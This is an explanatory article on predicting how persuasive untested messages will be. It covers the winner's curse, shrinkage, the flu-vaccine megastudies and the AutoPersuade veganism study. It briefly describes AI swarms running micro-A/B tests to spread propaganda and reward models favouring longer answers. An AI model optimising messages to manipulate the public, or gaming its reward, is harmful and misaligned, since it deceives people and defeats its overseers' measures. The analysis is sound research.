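# Predicting how persuasive new arguments will be, and why choosing the top-scoring ones disappoints

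## What it means to predict how persuasive an argument will be

Persuasion research studies how messages change what people believe, favour and do. Political campaigns, charities, health agencies and advertisers use it mostly to choose among several messages before paying to spread one. The traditional way to choose is to test every candidate on a sample of people. As a shortcut, researchers also collect people's reactions to a few hundred or a few thousand messages, fit a statistical model that links each message's wording to the reactions it drew, and use the model to score messages that nobody has tested.

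What such a score is worth depends first on which reaction the researchers recorded, because "persuasive" can stand for several different measurements.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

A persuasive effect is the average change in a stated attitude or behaviour that a message causes. Showing that the message caused the change requires an experiment. Researchers randomly assign some participants to read the message and the rest to a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question, such as how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that the voting age should fall to 16. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups' average answers should come from the message or from chance. If the readers average 58 and the control group 50, the estimated effect is 8 points. This average could reflect a small change in everyone or a large change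 in a few people, so it doesn't mean that 8% of people changed their minds.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured effects this way in experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with an AI chatbot. Chatbots told to rely on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best of the eight strategies beat that simple instruction by only 1.4 points.

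Detecting gaps that small takes many participants. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 500 people, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so two messages that truly differ by one point will often come out in the wrong order. Cutting the standard error to half a point takes 5,000 people per group. Asking participants for their opinion beforehand removes some of the noise, but testing a thousand messages that precisely is still beyond most budgets.

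### Cheaper measures, and why they can disagree

The usual shortcut is to show people two arguments and ask which is more convincing. This needs no control group, and one person can judge several pairs in a few minutes. Researchers can then use a standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn these choices into a single score for each argument and calculate the chance that any argument would be chosen over any other. Some researchers ask for ratings instead. Online platforms count clicks, likes and shares at almost no cost.

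None of these measures records a change of mind. A reader who already agrees with an argument can admire it without changing their view, and an opponent can grant that it is well made and still reject it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the same warning about ratings. People who rate a message highly may well be the people whose attitudes shift most, because some readers are both generous with ratings and easy to persuade. That correlation across readers doesn't show which message is most effective. Message A can have the higher average rating while message B shifts its audience further, even if the correlation among readers is strong for both. Anyone choosing a message needs a correlation across messages, which requires a measured effect for each one.

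The evidence for clicks is worse. Swayable's *Putting Metrics to the Test* compared videos' Facebook statistics with their persuasive effects, measured against a control group in a survey of 10,000 people, and found no correlation with clicks, likes, shares or time spent. Swayable sells such experiments, so it had an interest in that answer. *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, by Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues, studied 58 campaigns and found that models trained on clicks did no better than random guessing at predicting who would later buy. Those models chose people to show an advertisement to, which is a different task from choosing the advertisement. Clicks are attractive because purchases are so rare. In almost half of those campaigns, fewer than one showing in a million led to a purchase. Visits to the brand's website are also far more common than purchases, and they predicted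 buying well. So a measure that is easier to collect can work, but somebody has to check it against the real outcome first.

If the aim is to get people to act, stated attitudes are themselves a stand-in, and the evidence conflicts on how good a stand-in they are. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions. Across 15 versions of the conversation, the effect on support for the petition had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signing it. In a second experiment with eight strategies, giving people information about the issue improved attitudes the most but increased signatures the least. But *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether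 researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

The review rests on far more comparisons. Fifteen and eight data points are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 percentage points in their effect on signing, so noise could hide a moderate link. Yet the petition experiments also suggest a reason why attitudes and signing might not be closely linked. The strategies changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but affected signing mostly among people who already did. Attitude scores may therefore be a fair guide to which arguments will change minds but a poor guide to which will get sympathisers to act.

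### How a model turns text into a score

A statistical model works on numbers, so researchers must first convert the text into numbers. In the oldest approach, they decide what to look for and count it. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 55 such hand-coded features, including statistics, named sources, hedging words and signs of urgency. For most of them, it takes the number of matching words or phrases per 100 words of text, r, and converts it to 1 − e^(−0.5r). Two matches per 100 words give 0.63 and eight give nearly 1, so further repetition adds almost nothing. Each argument becomes 55 numbers, and a person can say what each one measures.

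A topic model needs less guidance. It finds recurring themes in a collection of texts and describes each argument by how much of each theme it contains, such as a lot of health, a little climate and no religion. People then label each theme after reading the texts that contain the most of it. An embedding needs even less guidance. It is a long list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can capture distinctions that nobody thought to code, but people can't interpret any single number in it. Some researchers extract topics from embeddings to get some of the advantages of both methods.

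In the simplest model, an argument's score is a weighted sum of its features. The next step is to fit the model by finding the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the reactions people gave. The model then scores a new argument by applying the same weights to that argument's features.

Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, borrowed a version of this from educational testing. There, the chance that a student answers a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Put a reader in place of the student and an argument in place of the question, and the model becomes:

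P(reader i responds to argument j) = σ(αᵢ − βⱼ), with βⱼ = w₁x₁ⱼ + w₂x₂ⱼ + …

Here αᵢ is how persuadable the reader is, βⱼ is how hard it is to be persuaded by the argument, the x's are the argument's text features, the w's are their weights, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Because the difficulty βⱼ is a weighted sum of text features, the model can calculate it for any new argument. The model would be useless for new arguments if each difficulty had to be estimated separately from readers' reactions.

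Kornilova and her co-authors used the model to predict whether a New York Times editorial would affect a particular reader. A baseline that used only the readers' general tendencies was right 66% of the time, and adding the editorial's text raised that to 75%. Much of the accuracy therefore came from knowing the readers, which doesn't help someone decide what to write.

### Testing the score on new messages

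A model with many weights can match the data it was fitted to by absorbing their accidents. The honest test is out-of-sample prediction: researchers set some messages aside, fit the model to the rest, and compare its scores for the held-out messages with the reactions those messages actually drew. The typical size of the misses is the out-of-sample error. R-squared puts the misses on a common scale:

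R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for every message)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for every message. On new messages, the model can do worse than that, which makes R² negative. Even the best model would score below 1, because the measured reactions contain sampling noise that no model can predict.

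A model's accuracy on such tests depends heavily on which outcome it predicts. With the same 55 features, Gong and colleagues predicted which of two arguments people would judge more convincing with 78% accuracy, but predicted whether an argument would shift a reader's attitude by more than one point with only 53%. The two percentages are not quite comparable. The published figures imply that only about a third of the cases in the attitude data were successes, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 67% of the time. A better measure is the share of predicted successes that were real, which was 36%, barely above the base rate of about a third. The 78% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers split the data by pair, so the same argument could appear in both the fitting and the testing data. Even so, the features were much more useful for predicting which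 arguments people would find convincing than for predicting which would change their attitudes.

### The average marginal component effect

Researchers often want to know which features make an argument persuasive, as well as how well the model predicts. They usually measure a feature's effect with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced in 2014 for conjoint experiments. In these experiments, people choose between profiles, such as imaginary political candidates, whose features the researchers set at random. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the change in the outcome when one feature changes and all the others stay fixed, averaged over the combinations in which the other features occur.

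An invented example shows what the averaging does. Let an argument contain a statistic or not, and a personal story or not, with these persuasive effects in percentage points:

| | No story | Story |
|---|---|---|
| No statistic | 0 | 5 |
| Statistic | 6 | 4 |

Adding a statistic to an argument gains 6 points if the argument has no story and loses 1 point if it has one. If half of all arguments contain a story and half contain a statistic, the AMCE of a statistic is (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 points and the AMCE of a story is (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 points. Both averages are correct, but a writer who uses both devices because both averages are positive gains only 4 points, compared with 6 for the statistic alone.

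The AMCE also depends on the mix of messages. If nine arguments in ten contained a story, the AMCE of a statistic would be 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.3, and the advice would reverse even though readers' responses had not changed. Jerzak, Chandra and Hazra (2025), in *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data*, stress this dependence and note that researchers commonly weight all combinations of features equally, although some are more common than others in real candidates or messages. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) adds that the AMCE averages over respondents. A feature that attracts half the audience and repels the other half can have an AMCE near zero.

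### Explaining, ranking and maximising

People use a fitted model for three jobs, and they often take success at one as evidence that it will succeed at the others. Explaining means finding which features make messages more persuasive on average, which is what the AMCE is designed for. Ranking means ordering untested messages so that a campaign can drop the weak ones. Maximising means finding or writing one message that is more persuasive than every message already known.

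A model can rank messages very well and still fail to pick the best one. If it put the bottom 90 of 100 messages in exactly the right order but shuffled the top ten at random, its order would still have a correlation of about 0.999 with the true ranking. It would have only a one in ten chance of picking the best message.

Finding the best message is harder for other reasons too. The best existing messages already contain most of what helps on average, so any further gain depends on how features combine. There are too many combinations to test, since ten features with four options each make more than a million. Jerzak and colleagues therefore think the single best combination can't be estimated reliably in large designs, and look instead for a range of good combinations close to what the experiment covered. Choosing the top score also favours messages whose scores are too high by luck, which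 is called the winner's curse. So a model can be right about what persuades on average and still fail to produce a message better than the best existing one. In *AutoPersuade*, Saenger, Hinck and colleagues (2024) found this with arguments for veganism.

The difference matters for misuse because a propagandist can now use language models to write thousands of candidate messages within hours and at little cost, but knowing which ones work is harder. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, write that coordinated AI accounts "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" on live audiences and spread the winning messages. These tests would rely largely on engagement data and user feedback, so the propagandist would still have to find out whether the winning messages change anyone's mind.

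## What happens when the highest-scoring message is chosen

Suppose a campaign scores 100 draft messages and runs the one with the highest score. How well that message does depends on how much the drafts differ in their true effects, how closely the scores follow those effects, and how many drafts there were.

### The expected effect of the top scorer

The drafts' true effects have mean μ and standard deviation τ. If scores and true effects are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a message whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected true effect of μ + ρτz. If the scores predict perfectly (ρ = 1), the message's true effect is also z standard deviations above average. With ρ = 0.5, its true effect is expected to be only half as many standard deviations above average, and with ρ = 0, its expected effect is μ, the same as for a draft picked at random.

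The highest of n normally distributed scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Putting that number in place of z gives the basic result:

expected true effect of the top scorer = μ + ρτ × E[max of n standard normals]

Experiments with political messages suggest μ = 2.27 and τ = 1.42 points as realistic values. If ρ = 0.5 and n = 100, the chosen message has an expected effect of 2.27 + 0.5 × 1.42 × 2.51, or about 4.1 points. The best message in the pool has an expected effect of 2.27 + 1.42 × 2.51, or about 5.8 points.

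| Drafts to choose from | True effect of the top scorer | True effect of the best draft | Top scorer's own estimate, if the score is unbiased but noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 11.5 |

The chosen message's 4.1 points is 1.8 more than a random pick would give, and roughly what the eleventh-best of the 100 drafts would achieve. The chosen message also has about an 8% chance of being worse than the average draft. A campaign that had already found a 5.8-point message through careful testing would lose 1.7 points by switching to the chosen one. To match its existing message using the same score, the campaign would have to choose from more than two million new drafts, and the score would have to stay equally accurate for texts that unusual.

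### The winner's curse and how shrinkage removes it

The last column of the table shows the effect the campaign would expect if it took its scores at face value. Each score here is an unbiased estimate of the message's effect, such as the result of a small experiment. These estimates correlate 0.5 with the true effects if their errors have a standard deviation of 2.46 points. A test with 100 readers per message is about that precise if the readers' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the control group is much larger. The winner among 100 drafts then has an estimated effect of 9.4 points and a true effect of 4.1.

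Each estimate is unbiased on its own, so the disappointment comes entirely from choosing the highest one. The top-scoring message is usually there both because it is good and because its estimate happened to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for decisions in general and gave the winner's curse its second name. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

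Expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. A simulation error had made their original figures too small, and they corrected them in 2007. When the true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed. The decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time in that case, so even a method that usually chooses correctly overestimates the value of its choice on average.

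The remedy is to pull every estimate toward the mean:

shrunk estimate = μ + w × (estimate − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the estimate. In the worked example σ² is three times τ², so w = 0.25. The winner's 9.4 becomes 2.27 + 0.25 × (9.4 − 2.27), or 4.1, which matches the message's true effect on average. In practice researchers don't know μ and τ, so they estimate them from the same experiment. They use the average of all the results as μ, and the variance of the results minus the variance expected from sampling noise as τ². With only a few messages, the estimate of τ is poor.

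Shrinkage corrects the forecast but usually doesn't change which message is chosen. If every message has the same standard error, all the estimates move toward the mean by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The order can change when some messages were tested more precisely than others. For example, an estimate of 7 points with a standard error of 2.46 shrinks to 3.5, while an estimate of 5 points with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 4.1, so the second message now ranks higher.

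A fitted model's top scores are not always too high. A well-calibrated regression already includes the shrinkage, so it would give the top draft in the example a score of about 4.1. Scores from an overfitted model, or from an AI judge marking texts out of ten, may still need shrinking. Researchers can check by plotting the measured effects of held-out messages against their scores. A slope of 1 means the scores need no shrinking on average, and the noisy scores in the example would have a slope of 0.25.

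### The dispute over the flu-vaccine messages

A "megastudy", a large experiment that tests many treatments at once, led to a dispute over how much this matters in practice. Two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger Health, sent patients one of 19 sets of text messages encouraging them to get a flu vaccine at an upcoming appointment. About 2,365 patients received each version. In the control group, 42% got vaccinated. The messages raised this by 2.1 percentage points on average and the best one raised it by 4.6, so the best one looked more than twice as effective as the average.

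Bowen, Green and Simmons (2022), in *Making megastudies more effective*, asked what the study would have found if all 19 messages had been equally good. They simulated 19 people each flipping a coin 2,365 times, with a 44.1% chance of heads, and compared them with a control coin at 42%. On average, the luckiest flipper appeared to beat the control coin by 4.0 points, not much less than the real winner's 4.6. The formula above also gives 4.0. Each vaccination rate has a standard error of about 1.02 points, and the highest of 19 standard normals averages 1.84, so the expected lead is 2.1 + 1.02 × 1.84 = 4.0 points.

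Bowen and his co-authors then applied several shrinkage methods to the real results. The methods moved the 19 estimates between 71% and 88% of the way to their average, and the one that best predicted held-out data moved them 85%. That much shrinkage would leave the winning message with an effect of about 2.5 points. The original analysis also could not reject the possibility that all the messages worked equally well.

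Angela Duckworth and Katherine Milkman, who worked on the megastudy, do not seem to have answered this critique directly, but they accept its statistical premise. In *A guide to megastudies* (2022), they write that the top message's estimated effect is probably too high and recommend shrinking it. They still think policymakers should adopt the top message, which is consistent because it remains the best guess even after shrinkage.

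A stronger example is a megastudy of 22 messages with nearly 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers. Its best message told people that a flu shot was "waiting for you". According to The Communication Initiative's summary of *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies*, shrinkage reduced that message's estimated effect only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Bowen and colleagues also found little need for shrinkage across all 22 messages. However, ten of the top 11 involved texts on more than one day, while ten of the bottom 11 involved a single day. When they analysed only the 11 multi-day messages, the estimates shrank by 72% to 100%. So even with more than 300,000 people in those groups, the study could show that repeated reminders work better but could not identify which of them was best.

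The three top messages in the Penn–Geisinger study all said that a vaccine was "reserved for you", which suggests that their ranking was not just luck. *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) compared one of these with a near-identical message saying that flu shots were available. Vaccination rates were 34.6% with the "reserved" message and 33.2% with the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a slight harm to a gain of more than 3 points. That range is too wide to support Bowen and colleagues, who cite the result as a sign that the winning wording adds nothing. The comparison was also part of the same megastudy, so it is not an independent replication.

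Separate trials are more informative. In *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, telling patients to "claim your dose" added 1.09 points to the effect of a reminder. *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gain of 0.79 points for booster shots, although that comparison was exploratory. Wording that gives people a sense of ownership therefore probably does help, by about one point. The flu megastudy seems to have identified a feature that works but greatly overestimated the winning message's lead.

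### Better estimates do not mean better choices

Statisticians have developed several ways to estimate a winner's effect without overstating it, and the right one depends on what the user wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three quantities. The selective winner's curse is the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its own true effect, which in the worked example is 9.4 − 4.1 = 5.3 points. The global winner's curse is the amount by which that estimate exceeds the true effect of the best draft, or 9.4 − 5.8 = 3.6 points. The difference between the two, 1.7 points, is the regret, which is the effect the campaign loses by not picking the best draft.

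The simplest correction is sample splitting. Researchers use half the participants to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its effect. The second half played no part in the choice, so its estimate has no winner's curse. Cross-fitting repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two results. Isaiah Andrews and colleagues proposed a method that uses all the data. A winner's estimate has to be higher than the runner-up's, so it follows a normal distribution with the lower part cut off, and their method works back from that shape to estimate the true effect. If the top two are nearly tied, the resulting confidence interval can become infinitely wide. Their hybrid method prevents this by keeping the interval within a second, more cautious one that is valid for all the messages at once.

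Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulations, along with their own method for confidence intervals, which is based on empirical likelihood. No method was best in every simulation. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the options were close together, and leaving the winner's estimate uncorrected was best when one option was far ahead. In simulations modelled on a commercial testing platform, shrinkage had the smallest typical error and their new method gave the most reliable intervals. Most of the simulations had only two options, so the ranking of methods may not hold for hundreds of messages.

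No method had lower regret than picking the message with the highest raw average across all the data. Sample splitting makes the choice worse because it uses only half the readers. If two messages truly differ by one point, with 500 readers each and a standard deviation of 25, the worse message scores higher 26% of the time. Holding back half the readers raises that to 33%.

Collecting the data differently improves the choice. Bowen and colleagues recommend adaptive assignment, which sends more of the later participants to the messages that are still plausible winners. They tested it on 1,500 people doing a typing task under 60 treatments, only one of which paid by results. It picked out that treatment, whereas their simulations suggest that equal groups would have done so only 55% of the time.

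All of these corrections deal with sampling noise in an experiment that included the winning message. They can't correct a model's score for an untested message, because a model can be wrong for reasons unrelated to sample size. The reliable check for such a message is a new experiment with new participants.

### Why the score says less about good messages

A correlation of 0.5 across all the drafts does not mean a correlation of 0.5 among the good ones. Within the top tenth by score, the scores themselves differ much less. Their standard deviation is only 0.41 of what it is across the whole pool, while the part of the true effects that the score misses varies as much as before. Writing s for that fraction, the correlation within the group is:

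ρs / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²s²)

With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.41, the correlation within the top tenth is about 0.23, and within the top hundredth it is about 0.18. The higher-scoring of two randomly chosen drafts is truly better 67% of the time, but for two drafts from the top tenth the figure is about 57%. An extra standard deviation of score still predicts another 0.71 points of effect, but the top drafts' scores are too close together for this to separate them reliably.

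This is a reason to use such a score to make a shortlist. The ten highest scorers out of 100 have an average true effect of about 3.5 points, and their effects still vary a good deal. If the campaign tested those ten on 5,000 people each and ran the best performer, it could expect an effect of about 5.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the top scorer and 5.8 for the best of the 100 drafts.

### When choosing the top score gains nothing

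As long as ρ is above zero and the distributions are normal, the top-scoring message has a higher expected effect than the average draft, and choosing from more drafts raises that effect further. The winner's curse therefore explains why a message falls short of its forecast, but not why a campaign would see no improvement at all as it chooses from more drafts. That can happen only if one of these assumptions fails.

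How much choosing the top-scoring message disappoints depends partly on the shape of the errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the severity of this problem depends on how common extreme errors are. With normal errors, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers falls toward zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, where large errors are more common, and the goal has an upper limit, the gain from choosing higher scores levels off. Once a score exceeds the largest possible true effect, the excess must be error, and a still higher score carries no further information about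 the goal. When extreme errors are even more common, the highest scores can go with worse outcomes.

A feature can also stop helping beyond a certain amount. Suppose each supporting fact in a message adds one point, up to four facts, and further facts add nothing. Researchers test nine messages with zero to eight facts and fit a straight line. The line's scores correlate 0.89 with the true effects, which would count as excellent. The line gives the message with eight facts a score of 4.9 and the one with four facts 2.9, but both have a true effect of 4, so a campaign that already uses four facts would gain nothing by switching to eight.

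Interactions between features cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of statistics and stories, a weighted sum fitted to the four messages produces scores that correlate 0.64 with the true effects. But it gives its highest score, 5.75, to the message with both features, whose true effect is 4 points. The average true effect of the four messages is 3.75 points, so choosing the top-scoring message gains only 0.25 points on average over picking one at random.

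The booster trial may contain a real case of two approaches that work separately but add little to each other. Compared with no message, a reminder citing doctors' recommendations raised vaccinations by 1.32 points, and a reminder with ownership wording and a link to a specific pharmacy raised them by 1.93. Adding the doctors' recommendation to messages that already had ownership wording and a link raised vaccinations by only 0.09 points. Saccardo and colleagues suggest that the two approaches may be substitutes. But the doctors' recommendation may also have had no effect at all. The trial didn't test a plain reminder with neither the recommendation nor a link, so the reminder alone could account for the 1.32 points.

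Predictions can also fail for candidates unlike anything in the data. Suppose the tested messages contain zero, one or two urgent phrases and have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points. A linear model fitted to them would predict 11 points for a text with ten urgent phrases, which most readers would delete as spam. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the extremal form of the law, in which selection pushes the options into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In the regressional form, which is the ordinary case, choosing a high score also means choosing its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, describes the regressional form as the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian shrinkage deals with it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the original data contain no sign of the change.

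In the causal form, a feature correlates with success but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length in language model answers. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model may learn to reward length, and choosing the answers it scores highest then favours longer ones that are no better. The same would happen to a campaign that padded its messages. The adversarial form requires someone with different aims, such as a copywriter who is paid by the score and learns what raises it.

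Finally, the score may predict something other than persuasion. Saccardo and colleagues showed online participants several messages that corrected misconceptions about the booster or praised people for their earlier vaccinations. Participants rated these as more persuasive than a simple reminder and said they were more likely to get the booster, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. But when more than 111,000 patients received the messages by text, none of these additions detectably increased vaccinations over the simple reminder. A model that perfectly predicted the online answers would still have recommended them. The trial can't rule out a benefit of up to about 0.9 percentage points, which is as large as the benefit from ownership wording.

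## Arguments for veganism: a model right on average that could not beat the best

Saenger and colleagues built AutoPersuade to explain which themes make an argument for veganism convincing, and to use that knowledge to write better arguments. Tests with new readers supported the explanation when the researchers rewrote ordinary arguments, but new arguments based on the best existing ones did not beat the originals.

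### From 5,180 choices to ten themes

The project began with 1,309 short arguments on subjects ranging from slaughterhouse secrecy to farming's water use. Saenger and colleagues recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay, and accepted only workers the site had recognized for consistently good work. Each of the 1,036 workers read five pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one in each pair. The researchers used these 5,180 choices to calculate a Bradley–Terry score for each argument. Each choice involved two arguments, so the average argument appeared in only about eight choices.

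Readers chose which argument seemed more convincing. Nobody measured whether they changed their diet or their opinion of veganism. Saenger and colleagues acknowledge that such self-reports may differ a lot from behaviour, and that MTurk workers may not resemble the people a campaign wants to reach.

To represent the texts as numbers, the researchers used an OpenAI model that gives each argument an embedding of 1,536 numbers. They then wrote their own topic model, the "supervised semi-non-negative" or SUN model, which rests on two approximations:

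M ≈ WB and Y ≈ Wγ

M contains the embeddings, with one row per argument. W contains each argument's loadings, the amounts of each theme in it, and B describes each theme in terms of the embedding's numbers. Y contains the Bradley–Terry scores, standardised to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Each entry of γ is how much one unit of a theme raises or lowers the score.

Embeddings contain negative numbers, but the model's loadings can't be negative. This makes the themes easier for people to interpret, because each loading can be read as how much of a theme an argument contains. Unlike in many topic models, the loadings don't have to add up to one. This matters for measuring effects, because if they did, an argument could gain health content only by losing some other theme.

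A simpler approach would be to find the themes first and then check how they relate to persuasion. The SUN model does both at once by minimising a combined loss:

loss = α × ½‖M − WB‖² + (1 − α) × ½‖Y − Wγ‖²

The first term measures how badly the themes reproduce the texts, and the second how badly they reproduce the readers' reactions. The reactions have almost no effect on the themes when α is near 1, but they almost entirely determine them when α is near 0, and the themes may then make no sense to a person. Placing the weighted embeddings and the weighted scores side by side in one large matrix merges the two terms into a single problem. A standard algorithm then improves W and the other parameters in turn.

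This procedure can produce different themes depending on where it starts, so the lowest loss isn't enough to choose a version. Saenger and colleagues compared many versions by how well each predicted held-out scores, and also read the arguments in which each theme was strongest to see whether those arguments had something in common. They chose ten themes and α = 0.5. Repeating the process with a different embedding model gave ten themes that roughly matched the first ten, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.8.

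### Scoring an argument the model has not seen

To score a new argument, the researchers compute its embedding, keep B fixed, and find the ten non-negative loadings w that bring wB closest to that embedding. The predicted score is wγ, a weighted sum of the loadings. For example, suppose an argument has a loading of 2 on a health theme with a weight of 0.10 and a loading of 1 on an animal-rights theme with a weight of −0.18. Its predicted score is 2 × 0.10 − 0.18 = 0.02, which means it should do about as well as the average argument.

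The model's mean squared error on held-out arguments was 0.70. Because the scores are standardised, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1, so the model's R² was about 0.3. That figure may be somewhat generous, because the held-out arguments may have been easier to predict. The error on the arguments used for fitting was higher, at 0.82, which Saenger and colleagues attribute to outliers.

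### Which themes helped

To estimate the themes' effects, the researchers used 505 arguments that had played no part in finding the themes. They regressed these arguments' scores on the ten loadings and on length in characters. Six themes had effects that differed detectably from zero:

| Theme | Change in score per unit of the theme |
|---|---|
| Inefficient use of resources | +0.13 |
| Health benefits | +0.10 |
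| Individual contributions and responsibility | +0.06 |
| Answering criticism of veganism | −0.09 |
| Morals, ethics and justifications | −0.13 |
| Animal rights and speciesism | −0.18 |

One unit is one standard deviation of the theme's loading, and each effect has a standard error of about 0.03. Practical arguments about waste and health did well with these readers, while arguments about morality did badly, especially those that compared the treatment of animals to the oppression of people.

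The regression's R² of 0.26 comes partly from the arguments' themes and partly from their length. Each extra character went with a score 0.0052 higher, so 25 characters, or about four words, went with the same increase as a full unit of the best theme. The published statistics imply that removing length from the regression would reduce R² to about 0.18, a larger drop than removing any single theme would cause.

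Saenger and colleagues call the themes' effects average marginal component effects (AMCEs). In an ordinary conjoint experiment, random assignment makes the AMCE the difference in average outcomes between profiles with and without a feature, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* explains. In the veganism study, the researchers randomised which arguments each reader saw, but not which themes each argument contained. Arguments about resources, for example, may also contain more figures or be better written. The regression coefficients are causal effects only if no other persuasive quality tends to accompany a theme. Checking that required deliberately changing a theme in an experiment.

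### Three tests with new arguments

Saenger and colleagues ran three such experiments, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write the new arguments.

In one experiment, the researchers varied how much of a single theme, the inefficient use of resources, appeared in arguments drawn at random from the whole collection. GPT-4 increased the theme in 200 arguments that had little of it and reduced it in 100 that had a lot. After checking that the loadings had changed as intended, the researchers kept 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Then 100 workers made 500 choices, each between a rewritten argument and its original.

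Another was a tournament among 100 arguments. It included the 45 original arguments with the highest Bradley–Terry scores, ten that GPT-4 wrote when asked simply for its most persuasive argument, and 45 new arguments chosen using the model's predictions. To create the new arguments, the researchers picked 20 of the top originals as sources. They had GPT-4 combine these in pairs, which produced 760 synthesised arguments, and write 60 versions that put more emphasis on a source's main theme. They discarded any argument whose predicted score was no higher than its sources' predicted scores, or whose main themes were not the intended ones. From the rest, they chose 30 synthesised and 15 emphasised arguments with high predicted scores, leaving out near-duplicates. In the tournament, 198 workers made 990 choices between randomly paired arguments.

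The last experiment compared each of the same 45 model-guided arguments only with the original or originals it came from. In total, 102 workers made 510 choices.

| Experiment | Group | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theme changed | Theme increased | 69.7% | 65.3–74.1 |
| | Theme decreased | 31.7% | 22.7–41.4 |
| Tournament | Synthesised | 54.0% | 49.9–58.3 |
| | More emphasis | 51.8% | 46.3–56.8 |
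| | GPT-4's own best | 51.1% | 44.4–57.1 |
| | Top originals | 45.4% | 41.4–49.1 |
| New arguments against their sources | Synthesised | 48.5% | 44.3–53.1 |
| | More emphasis | 45.9% | 35.8–56.4 |
| | Originals | 52.0% | 47.4–56.3 |

The theme experiment supports the model's account of ordinary arguments. GPT-4 wrote both the rewrites that won and the rewrites that lost, so its writing style can't explain the result.

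In the tournament, the synthesised arguments had a higher win rate than the top originals, and the interval for the difference runs from 1.5 to 15.7 percentage points. But the interval for their lead over GPT-4's own best runs from −5.5 to 12.1 points, which includes zero. The tournament therefore doesn't show that collecting 5,180 choices and fitting a model produced better arguments than asking GPT-4 for one.

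### Why synthesised arguments beat the field but not their sources

In the tournament, a synthesised argument could face any of the 45 top originals or an argument from one of the other groups, but in the last experiment it faced only its own sources. If the 20 originals chosen as sources were better than the other 25, a synthesised argument could do well in the tournament without improving on its sources.

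As a rough check, suppose the sources and all the new arguments were equally convincing, and each would win 60% of its choices against the other 25 originals. The synthesised arguments would then win 53.6% of their choices in the tournament, the emphasised ones 52.9%, GPT-4's own best 52.8% and the originals 44.4%. These figures are close to the real results, even though no new argument in this scenario is better than its source.

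Chance could also explain much of the gap between 54.0% and 48.5%, since a true win rate of 51% or 52% lies inside both intervals. The intervals are probably too narrow, because Saenger and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual choices. That method treats one worker's five choices as independent and the 30 synthesised arguments as the only ones of interest, whereas a campaign would want to know how the next 30 would do.

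### Did the themes stop working among the best arguments?

Saenger and colleagues conclude that a theme's effect on a typical argument differs from its effect among the most persuasive ones. This is plausible, since a strong argument about wasted resources may not become more persuasive with another sentence about waste. But other explanations also fit the data.

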